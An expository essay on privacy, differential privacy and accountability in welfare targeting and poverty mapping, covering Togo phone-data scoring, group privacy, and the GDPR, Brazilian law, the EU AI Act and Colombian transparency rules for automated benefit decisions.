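When a grant is meant only for poor people, anyone who sees a family collect it learns that the family is probably poor. In the invented village A, 60 of the 100 households are poor, and the household test passes 42 of them along with 8 others. If all 50 receive grants, a neighbour who sees a family collect one can raise their estimate of the chance that it is poor from 60 to 84 percent. A more accurate test would reveal more. If the government pays all 100 households, the neighbour learns nothing new from seeing a family collect the grant.

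Outsiders can learn something about village A's households from the government's choice. If village B has 20 poor households, 40 percent of households in the two villages together are poor. Once people know that the government chose A for its poverty, they have reason to think any family there is more likely to be poor than one in B. This applies even to the 40 families in A that are not poor.

Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, interviewed 32 villagers in rural Togo about what they would not want others to know. The villagers worried far more about their neighbours than about the state, and they mentioned money most often. Fourteen said that disclosure could bring shame, nine feared jealousy, and six feared losing control of their money, usually to a spouse. One woman had been unable to feed her family for three days and had told only her brother-in-law.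 She would not have minded the government knowing, because officials lived far away and might help.

Many interviewees thought at first that the researchers worked for the cash programme, which may have made them more likely to see the government as a source of help. Still, their fears suggest a problem with paying everyone. A grant reveals that a family may be poor and that it has cash. Paying the whole village hides only the poverty. One woman kept her earnings secret because her husband would take them and beat her. She might be able to hide a grant that only some people receive, but her husband would know about one that everyone gets.

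Kahn and colleagues chose villages where the programme had selected people in different ways, and noticed no differences between the villages. They did not ask people to compare the methods, so the interviews do not show which one villagers would prefer.

### Hiding one person in a statistic

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from the results an organisation releases. The organisation adds enough random noise to a result that changing one person's data would barely change the chance of any particular answer.

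An average published without noise can reveal information about a single household. If a neighbour knows which of 99 of the 100 households in village A are poor and the government publishes the exact poverty rate, the neighbour can work out whether the last household is poor, because that household changes the rate by one percentage point. If noise typically moves the published rate by five points, the neighbour would be right about 54 percent of the time, which is little better than guessing.

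Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, use a version with a privacy parameter ψ, where a smaller value means stronger protection. Let *M*(*x*) be the randomised result from data *x*, and let *x*′ be the same data with one person's entry changed. The requirement is

$$D_\alpha\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x')\big)\le \psi\alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha>1$$

*D* is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For the share of poor households in an area with *N* households, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1/(*N*√(2ψ)) is enough. The five points in village A correspond to a ψ of 0.02.

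At that level of protection, the noise would be half a point in a district of 1,000 households and 25 points in a hamlet of 20, which would make the hamlet's score almost worthless. Smaller areas allow more precise targeting but need more noise.

Ordinary differential privacy does not work for a list of who gets a grant. It requires that changing one woman's data barely affect any entry on the list, including her own, so her poverty could barely affect whether she got a grant. Joint differential privacy lets her own result depend on her data as much as necessary, but requires that changing her data barely affect everyone else's results, taken together. Even if all her neighbours compared their decision letters, they would learn almost nothing about her.

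Joint differential privacy protects an applicant only while her own result stays private. If her neighbours see her collect the money, they learn that she qualified. Jacobsen and Kohli cite the shame and jealousy described in the Togolese interviews as a reason for their work, but joint differential privacy cannot stop neighbours from seeing a payment, so somebody would also have to deliver the money discreetly.

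### A private cutoff and noisy village scores

To choose individuals, Jacobsen and Kohli publish a cutoff that reveals little about anyone's score. Their method divides the scores into narrow bands, counts the people in each, and keeps a running total from the poorest band up, adding noise to every total. After adding a safety margin, it sets the cutoff at the lower edge of the first band where the total reaches the number of grants. Each person learns privately whether their score falls below the cutoff. If many people have the same score, the method first shifts each score slightly at random so that the cutoff can separate them.

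In an example with 1,000 people, scores from 0 to 100, bands one point wide and money for 300 grants, the margin is 76 people if ψ is 0.02 and the chance of overspending is at most 2.5 percent. If the noisy total is 218 people up to a score of 24 and 231 up to 25, adding the margin gives 294 and 307. The cutoff is therefore 24, because 307 exceeds the 300 available grants. If 226 people actually score 24 or less, 74 grants are left unspent.

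That margin is large for a small programme, but it hardly grows with the population. For a million people, 300,000 grants and 100,000 bands, it is only about 180 people.

To choose places, the method adds noise to each area's share of well-off people, ranks the areas by the noisy shares and pays everyone in the poorest ones. The noise mostly changes the order of areas that are nearly alike. Five points of noise would almost never reverse the order of a village where 60 percent are poor and one where 20 percent are. It would reverse the order of villages at 60 and 55 percent about a quarter of the time, but with 100 households in each, only five fewer poor households would get grants as a result.

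In large populations, the loss from privacy becomes negligible under both methods as long as the number of grants grows in step with the population. The privacy level therefore has little effect on which method is better. What matters more is the cost of measuring people's welfare. Let λ be the cost of measuring one person divided by the cost of one grant, and *k*/*P* the share of the population that the budget could pay if it bought no data. Let ρ̄ be the average share of well-off people and *G* the Gini index of inequality between areas. When officials have to pay to measure each person, choosing areas has the better worst-case guarantee if

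$$\lambda > \frac{k}{P}\cdot\frac{\bar\rho(1-G)}{1-\bar\rho(1-G)}$$

The comparison between choosing areas and choosing individuals does not include the privacy parameter. If the budget covers 30 percent of people, 40 percent of people are well-off, and the Gini index between areas is 0.3, choosing areas is better once measuring a person costs more than about 12 percent of a grant. This threshold falls to 6 percent if the Gini index rises to 0.6, or to 4 percent if the index stays at 0.3 but the budget covers 10 percent of people. Choosing individuals requires measuring a substantial share of the population, while ranking areas requires only a small sample from each.

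Jacobsen and Kohli also consider a government that already holds some data on everyone and trains a model to predict who is poor. In this case, choosing areas does better when individual poverty is hard to predict, because chance differences between people cancel out in an area's average. This result is weaker than the first because it compares upper limits on each method's losses, and the limit for choosing individuals can be very loose. If poverty were as unpredictable as a coin toss, that limit would allow losses equal to half the population, even if the programme could pay only 30 percent of people.

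The model keeps most of the simplifications in Shirali and colleagues' work, such as equal gains for everyone below a cap. It drops the assumption that local staff can pass over well-off residents, because the staff's choices could also reveal private information. It leaves out repeated payments and people who change their behaviour to qualify. The officials running the programme can see the data, so the model limits what others can learn from the results but does not stop officials from misusing the records.

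### Phone data in Togo

Togo's phone scores used records that showed both phone numbers, the time, the duration and the mast used for each call. For mobile payments, they also showed the amount. The records contained no names, addresses or conversations. Before analysing them, Aiken and colleagues replaced each phone number with a code. They kept the records on secure university servers with restricted access, under a plan approved by the university's ethics committee. They also obtained consent from everyone in their phone survey before matching answers to phone records.

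The survey had 8,915 respondents, but the researchers used the finished model to estimate poverty for all of the roughly 5.8 million subscribers in the phone companies' 2020 records. Asking each subscriber for consent would have been slow in a pandemic, but consent to the survey covered only a tiny fraction of the people the model scored.

Someone could also identify some of the subscribers even after codes replace their phone numbers, as Aiken and colleagues acknowledge. A person's movements are often unique. Someone who knows that a nurse works at a clinic in one village, sleeps in another and visits her mother in a third might find the only code with that pattern, and then see everything else recorded under it.

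Kohli and Blumenstock simulated what would have happened if the phone companies had protected the records before sharing them. They assumed a national programme that paid 29 percent of 4.95 million people. Under standard differential privacy and k-anonymity (which makes each record identical to several others), the programme would have excluded an additional 115,000 to 240,000 poor people, raising exclusion error by about 8 to 17 percentage points.

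This loss is larger than the negligible one in Jacobsen and Kohli's model, but the two methods offer different protection. Jacobsen and Kohli add noise only to the cutoff, so officials still see accurate scores. The Togo simulation adds noise to the records themselves, so officials never receive accurate data. Privacy therefore involves little loss when people trust the government with their records, but more when they need protection from the government itself.

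Kohli and Blumenstock propose a compromise, targeted differential privacy, which hides the differences between people with similar records but not those between people whose records differ a lot. At one setting, a programme using it excluded only 2,000 more poor people than one using unprotected data. It was almost as good as standard differential privacy at preventing an attacker from isolating one person's record. But it gave much less protection against an attacker who tries to tell likely from unlikely values in the data, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for the standard method. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a programme cannot select poor people from data that hides who is poor.

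None of these methods would address the villagers' main worry. The programme told applicants by text message if they were not eligible, and many Togolese share phones. A husband who picks up the phone can read the message even if a university has encoded the number. Kahn and colleagues recommend screens and messages that do not reveal who the recipients are, limits on who may use the records, and a date for deleting them.

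### A map that names nobody

A poverty map contains no names, but it can still expose everyone who lives in a place. In *Group Privacy*, a collection of essays they edited, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) argue that privacy rules focus too much on whether an individual can be identified. Analysts who work with large datasets often study types of people and don't need to know who anyone is. Removing names may conceal who individuals are, but the group remains visible in the data.

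A map might correctly show a poverty rate of 95 percent for a settlement of 200 households, nearly all from one ethnic minority. Anyone who learns that a family lives there can then conclude that it is almost certainly poor. Differential privacy would not prevent this, because it is meant to let people learn about groups while protecting each member's data. The map would show nearly the same rate without that family's data, so people would draw the same conclusion about the family. Leaving out nearly empty squares, as the satellite wealth map does, protects an isolated farmhouse but not a settlement of this size.

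The most serious harms that Taylor and colleagues describe come from outside welfare. During the Rwandan genocide, killers chose victims by perceived ethnicity rather than as individuals. Data about groups can also save lives. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, researchers used phone records to see where people had fled from the capital, so that cholera prevention could reach them. No welfare map in these cases led to violence, and the closest evidence from welfare is milder: the stigma of Colombia's housing strata, and the Dutch government's decision to run SyRI only in "problem districts". But a map made to distribute food can outlast the programme, and a later government could use it to decide where to send police.

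### Who could speak for the group

It is hard to say who would hold a group's right to privacy. A group's membership can change quickly, as it does when passengers get on and off a bus. People whose phone habits place them in the same risk category may never have met, and they cannot elect a representative or agree on what they want. One view is therefore that only individuals have privacy, and that a group's privacy is just the sum of its members'.

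Taylor and colleagues reply that this gets the order wrong, because the group is created when somebody chooses a feature, such as living in a certain grid square. Grouping people can itself be the harm, and it can wrong them even if they never find out. Helm's *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data. A Literature Review* likewise says that one of the main new problems is groups whose members do not know they belong to them.

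This reply shows that people can suffer harm as a group, but it leaves open who should act for them. The problem is often less serious for poverty maps, because a village usually has a council or a chief who could object to its score. When software has just grouped forty claims into a cluster, the claimants have no such representative.

A representative could also do harm. Giving a community's data to a village elder would let a neighbour see it, and the Togolese villagers most wanted to hide their finances from their neighbours. A chief can dispute a village's average without seeing any household's record, so whoever represents the village need not hold its data. A chief also should not have a veto over the map, since better-off residents might prefer to keep the village off a list of poor places, even if neighbours who need the grant would then miss out on it.

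Duties on the government avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on anyone claiming a right. A law could forbid officials from using a food-aid map for policing or fraud checks, and require them to delete it by a set date. Such a law would protect even a group with no members willing or able to speak up, if a regulator enforced it.

### When an area score becomes personal data

Data protection laws mostly apply to information about individuals. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and Brazil's general data protection law uses nearly the same definition. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers data about an individual who is identifiable by or in relation to that data. Under all three, the average wealth of a village of 500 people is probably not personal data,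 but the same figure for an area containing a single farmhouse probably is.

An average becomes information about a person when an official applies it to them. If the lorry driver's file is marked "lives in a high-risk district" and that entry raises his fraud score, the file contains information about him, even though analysts calculated the district's risk from other people's records. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Under Brazil's law, data used to build a behavioural profile of an identified person may count as personal. India's definition of personal data doesn't mention profiling, but "data about an individual" should be wide enough to cover a label in a named person's file.

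Using a map to pay or skip a whole village is harder to classify. India's Act exempts research and statistics as long as nobody uses the data for a decision specific to one person. The makers of a village map could argue that they meet this condition because the decision concerns the village. Taylor and colleagues point out that when rules depend on identifying someone, nobody has a duty to tell the members of an anonymous group that their data played a part in a decision affecting the group.

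These definitions protect the people a map includes better than the people it leaves out. Once the government pays everyone in village A, it has a list of names, and the residents can ask what the list records about them. A poor family in village B may not be on any list. The family missed out on a grant because of the map, but the welfare office has no file on them that they could ask to see or correct.

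## Explanations, appeals and responsibility

A person left out by a welfare system can ask four questions: did anyone tell me, can I see the reason, can I correct it, and who is responsible? In the invented province, the proxy means test rejects the lorry driver's family, the poverty map leaves out a poor widow's village, and the phone-number alert delays the mother's child grant.

| Question | Household score | Poverty map | Cluster alert |
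|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone tell me? | Usually, in a letter | Often not, since nobody in the village applied | The payment stops, but the letter may not mention the other claims |
| Can I see the reason? | My recorded traits, but often not their weights | Yes, if the government publishes the map and its method | Rarely, because the office fears warning fraudsters |
| Can I correct it? | A wrong trait, but not the formula | Not on my own | I can prove my own claim, but the alert may remain |
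| Who must answer? | The surveying office and the ministry that set the formula | The mapmakers and the ministry that chose the cutoff | The fraud unit |

These are typical answers, and some governments do worse. Jharkhand and Telangana both cancelled household ration cards without notice.

Telling people what they are entitled to can increase what they receive. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in more than 550 Indonesian villages. In some of them, the government mailed cards to households entitled to subsidised rice. Those households received 26 percent more subsidy than similar ones in villages without cards, apparently because they could now bargain with local officials. Publicising the information in the village raised the subsidy by a further 16 percent. A refused family has less to bargain with, but it needs to know about the decision before it can appeal.

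### Correcting a record or an average

Suppose the surveyor recorded a neighbour's motorbike as the lorry driver's. Correcting the entry brings the family below the cutoff, so it qualifies. But if every entry is right and the family was refused because the formula leaves out the father's illness, it has nothing to correct. Most errors in a proxy means test are probably of this second kind, since recording errors added little to the formula's inclusion error in Niger. A right to correct data therefore does little for most wrongly refused families unless an official can also consider facts that the formula omits.

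The widow cannot correct her village's average by proving that she is poor, because one household barely changes it, but outsiders can check the average. If a journalist visits 20 randomly chosen households in a village that the published map puts at 20 percent poor, and finds that 13 are poor, the true rate is very unlikely to be below 40 percent. Those 20 visits could lead to grants for the whole village, while 20 successful household appeals would help 20 families.

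The journalist can do this without anyone's private file or a secret formula. A court or a parliamentary committee could commission the same check. But the check depends on somebody caring about the village, and a remote settlement may have no local newspaper or influential representative. Politicians will also lobby for places that the map has ranked correctly.

An individual can appeal without such an ally, but many people drop out before the end. Suppose a formula wrongly refuses 100 families. If 60 learn of the refusal, half of them appeal and 40 percent of the appeals succeed, only 12 families get the benefit. Even when India's Supreme Court ordered a verification in Telangana, only about a quarter of the families whose cards the state had cancelled submitted applications.

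Winning an appeal is harder when the claimant has to prove the office wrong. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Officials then asked people to disprove the result, often with payslips several years old. A cleaner who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and honestly claimed unemployment benefit in the second half would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefit.

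In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge the rulings or change the scheme, and other claimants could not cite them because the tribunal did not publish them. The practice continued until a Federal Court case ended it in November 2019, and the government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. An appeal decides one case, so an agency can keep using a faulty method after losing many appeals unless someone is obliged to apply the result to everyone else.

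### What correction rates measure

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of how often a system is wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Michigan's unemployment agency produced better evidence when it reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, whether or not the claimant had appealed. Software alone had made about 40,000 of these findings, and 85 percent of them were wrong. When staff were involved, 44 percent were wrong.

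Comparable figures for household registries are hard to find. The village assemblies that reviewed Mexico's PROGRESA lists removed only about 0.1 percent of households. But removing a household meant denouncing a neighbour in public, and the assemblies could not easily challenge a formula they did not understand, so the lists were not necessarily 99.9 percent accurate.

Validation meetings are more useful to people who were left out. The field workers' checks in Honduras and Peru, for example, gave wrongly ranked families a second chance without requiring them to show that someone else did not deserve help. But the meetings reveal who has claimed to be poor, which the Togolese villagers particularly wanted to hide from their neighbours, so governments should also offer a private way to appeal.

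### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has three exceptions: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and a law that authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. Welfare offices will usually rely on the third, so for them Article 22 mainly requires that the law protect claimants.

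The word "solely" excludes decisions in which an official has real influence, though Michigan's 44 percent error rate suggests that claimants need protection in those cases too. The Court of Justice has at least prevented offices from avoiding the article by dividing the work between them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Calculating a need score in one department would probably count as an automated decision if another department follows the score.

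The court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case on the GDPR's related right to information. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. One acceptable approach is to explain how different data would have changed the result. The lorry driver could then learn that the motorbike changed his result, which would help him far more than a list of weights.

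These rules fit the widow's case poorly, because Article 22 concerns decisions about a person whose data an organisation processes, and the office that skipped her village may hold no data on her. She has a much stronger case if officials enter the village's score in her file and software uses it to refuse her. A cluster alert falls under Article 22 if software stops the payments by itself, but probably not if an official examines each claim and is free to release it.

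A reform could still change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the European Commission's proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among member states dropped that change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on 22 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position and would next negotiate with the Parliament.

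Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and were made solely by automated processing. They can also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures used, but the organisation may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

The review does not have to involve a human. The 2018 law originally required a human reviewer, but a presidential decree removed that requirement before the law took effect, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. Running the same software again could arguably satisfy the law, but it would be of little use to a claimant if the rules themselves caused the wrong decision.

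Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law should cover an applicant to Bolsa Família whom software places in the queue, even though her place depends partly on her municipality's estimated coverage. She could ask which criteria put her there, but a reviewer might only confirm that the software used the official estimate, without checking whether the estimate was right. As in Europe, people in a place that a programme never considered would struggle to show that any decision had been made about them. India's data protection Act has no equivalent right to contest an automated decision, so families there depend on programme rules and the courts.

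### The EU AI Act's rules for public benefits

The EU AI Act regulates some systems whether or not an official makes the final decision. Point 5(a) of Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim these benefits and services. Developers must test and document high-risk systems. Public bodies that use them must arrange human oversight and tell people that they are subject to the system.

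The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) give examples of which systems count as high-risk. A system that flags applications for possible fraud counts even if a case handler then investigates, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A system that ranks eligible applicants when money is short also counts. Systems that translate applications or merely decide which office should handle them are exempt. The high-risk category also excludes tax remission, although it could help a poor household as much as a grant of the same value.

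Point 5(a) refers to the eligibility of "natural persons", meaning individual people. One of the Commission's examples is a system that ranks applicants for social housing partly by location, so an area score that feeds into a personal score seems to be covered. It is less clear whether a map that chooses whole villages is covered. Its makers could say that it doesn't assess individuals. The widow could answer that if everyone in the chosen villages is eligible and nobody else is, the map determines eligibility just as a household test does.

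She has the better argument on the purpose of the rule. The Commission excludes systems that identify people who need preventive care, but only if nobody uses the results to prioritise people, exclude them or otherwise influence access. A map used only to decide where to advertise a benefit might meet that condition, but one used to decide where to pay it would not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that it is a non-binding draft and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so it cannot settle the matter.

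A cluster alert about a childminding agency may look like an assessment of a company, which would fall outside point 5(a), but it becomes an assessment of people's claims once officials use it to hold up parents' allowances. For point 5(a) to apply, the software must also count as AI. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a system to infer from its input how to generate an output. If an official writes a rule to hold any claim whose phone number appears on ten others, the software carrying it out probably does not qualify, even though the rule would stop the mother's grant just as effectively as a machine-learning model would.

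European claimants must also wait for most of these protections. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for benefit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

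Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), a person significantly affected by a decision can obtain from the body using a high-risk AI system a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right to an explanation.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86 of the Act, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. An office could reply that no benefit system is high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, and that an unchanged older system does not have to comply until 2030. No court has settled this, and until one does, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

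### Access to the formula

Colombia has approached the problem through freedom of information, which does not require claimants to show that a decision was about them. A case there began with CoronApp, a pandemic app. In Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025), the Constitutional Court found that the authorities had shown neither a legal basis for keeping the source code secret nor a specific harm that outweighed the benefit of publishing it. On 26 February 2025, the court ordered the code's release, according to OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency*.

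CoronApp did not distribute benefits, but the ruling matters for systems that do. The court required public bodies to follow a principle of maximum disclosure for automated decision systems. It also ordered general standards, which two oversight bodies, the Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo, issued in September 2025 as *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado*. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that public bodies must publish information about the algorithms they use and answer a request for source code with either the code or an explanation of it. Their contractors must follow the standards too.

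These duties should extend to Sisbén and the income registry that is due to replace it, because public bodies run both. A Colombian ministry would also find it harder than Telangana did to refuse disclosure by citing a company's rights. But a body that can choose between releasing code and giving an explanation could reply vaguely, and full disclosure can make scores easier to manipulate, as seems to have happened with the first Sisbén. Researchers found that manipulation by looking at the distribution of scores, so a government that keeps some weights secret could still help others detect manipulation by publishing how many households score on each side of the cutoff.

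In Britain, what people learn through a general right to information depends on their persistence. Currie and Spring examined 51 freedom-of-information requests about the welfare department's fraud-detection tools. The department fully answered seven and partly answered 24. It often refused on the grounds that fraudsters could exploit the answers. Two people who requested an impact assessment of one model got nothing, while two others got a heavily redacted copy after complaining to the regulator.

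Even so, the department eventually released, in response to a request, its fairness analysis of a model that scores applications for benefit advances. The analysis found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. No single claimant could have discovered this by appealing, because one person's file can't show a pattern across groups.

### Open classifications of neighbourhoods

Governments could remove much of the secrecy around area labels by using classifications with public methods. Britain's Output Area Classification, which groups small neighbourhoods by their census characteristics, already has public inputs and construction, so independent researchers can check how it labels each area. Singleton, in *The case for open geodemographics in public policy*, argues that any classification used to allocate resources or assess risk should be as open. Residents should also have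 the right to know how the government has classified their homes and how this affects the services they receive. Singleton directs the service that supplies the Output Area Classification, so the argument partly favours that service's own product, but the standard could apply to any supplier.

With an open classification, a tenant could look up a postcode's label, and a council could test whether fraud checks in areas with that label find anything more often than random checks do. A researcher could change one input and see which neighbourhoods moved to another group.

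Making area labels public is not enough by itself. Xantura's fraud software took its area labels from the public British classification, but the software's weights were still secret. A published average for an area can also be wrong for an individual resident.

### Who has to answer

Several organisations usually contribute to one refusal, and each can truthfully say that another made the decisive choice.

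| Who | What they decide | What they can put right |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How software matches records or calculates scores | A faulty method |
| Statistics office | Which surveys and censuses go into an estimate | An outdated or imprecise average |
| Ministry | The cutoff, and what happens after a flag | Rules that exclude poor people or stop payments too early |
| Front-line official | What goes on the form, and sometimes whether to overrule | A wrong entry or an obvious mismatch |

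Suppose a statistics office publishes an estimate for the widow's village with a wide margin of error, and the ministry ignores the margin when it ranks villages. The ministry should answer for the refusal, because the office was honest about the uncertainty. If the office instead used a twenty-year-old census and reported a narrow margin, the office bears much of the responsibility. The local official whom the widow meets can't change the estimate or the cutoff.

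The AI Act divides duties between a provider, which develops a system, and a deployer, which uses it. A public body that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name is also the provider, so a city could not leave all the technical duties to its consultants. Article 86 makes the deployer responsible for explaining a decision. This suits claimants, who deal with the welfare office and may never have heard of the vendor, but the office can explain only what its contract with the vendor entitles it to know.

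Front-line officials can be a safeguard only if they are free to disagree with the software. British council staff could raise a fraud score but not lower it, and officials in Telangana had to justify overruling a match but not accepting one. Under rules like these, an official who follows a wrong flag takes less personal risk than one who rejects it.

Currie and Spring report that the British welfare department sends caseworkers a random sample of applications that its model did not rate as high-risk, along with those it did. The department does not tell caseworkers about the sample, so it can test their judgement as well as the model. If they find errors almost as often in the random sample as in the high-risk applications, the model is adding little. The method would work equally well for neighbourhood labels and cluster alerts. But the department has refused requests for the accuracy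 and error rates of its analytical tools, so outsiders have to trust that it acts on the results.

Independent auditors may need legal power to access these systems, since Amnesty International could not obtain Telangana's matching software. In Europe, the 2026 amendments confirm that public bodies protecting fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the AI supervisory authority, which can request it from the developer or the user. The amendments also allow users of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An auditor with both the documentation and the sensitive data could compare how often a system wrongly flags people in different ethnic groups and districts, which the widow and the lorry driver could not do from their own letters.
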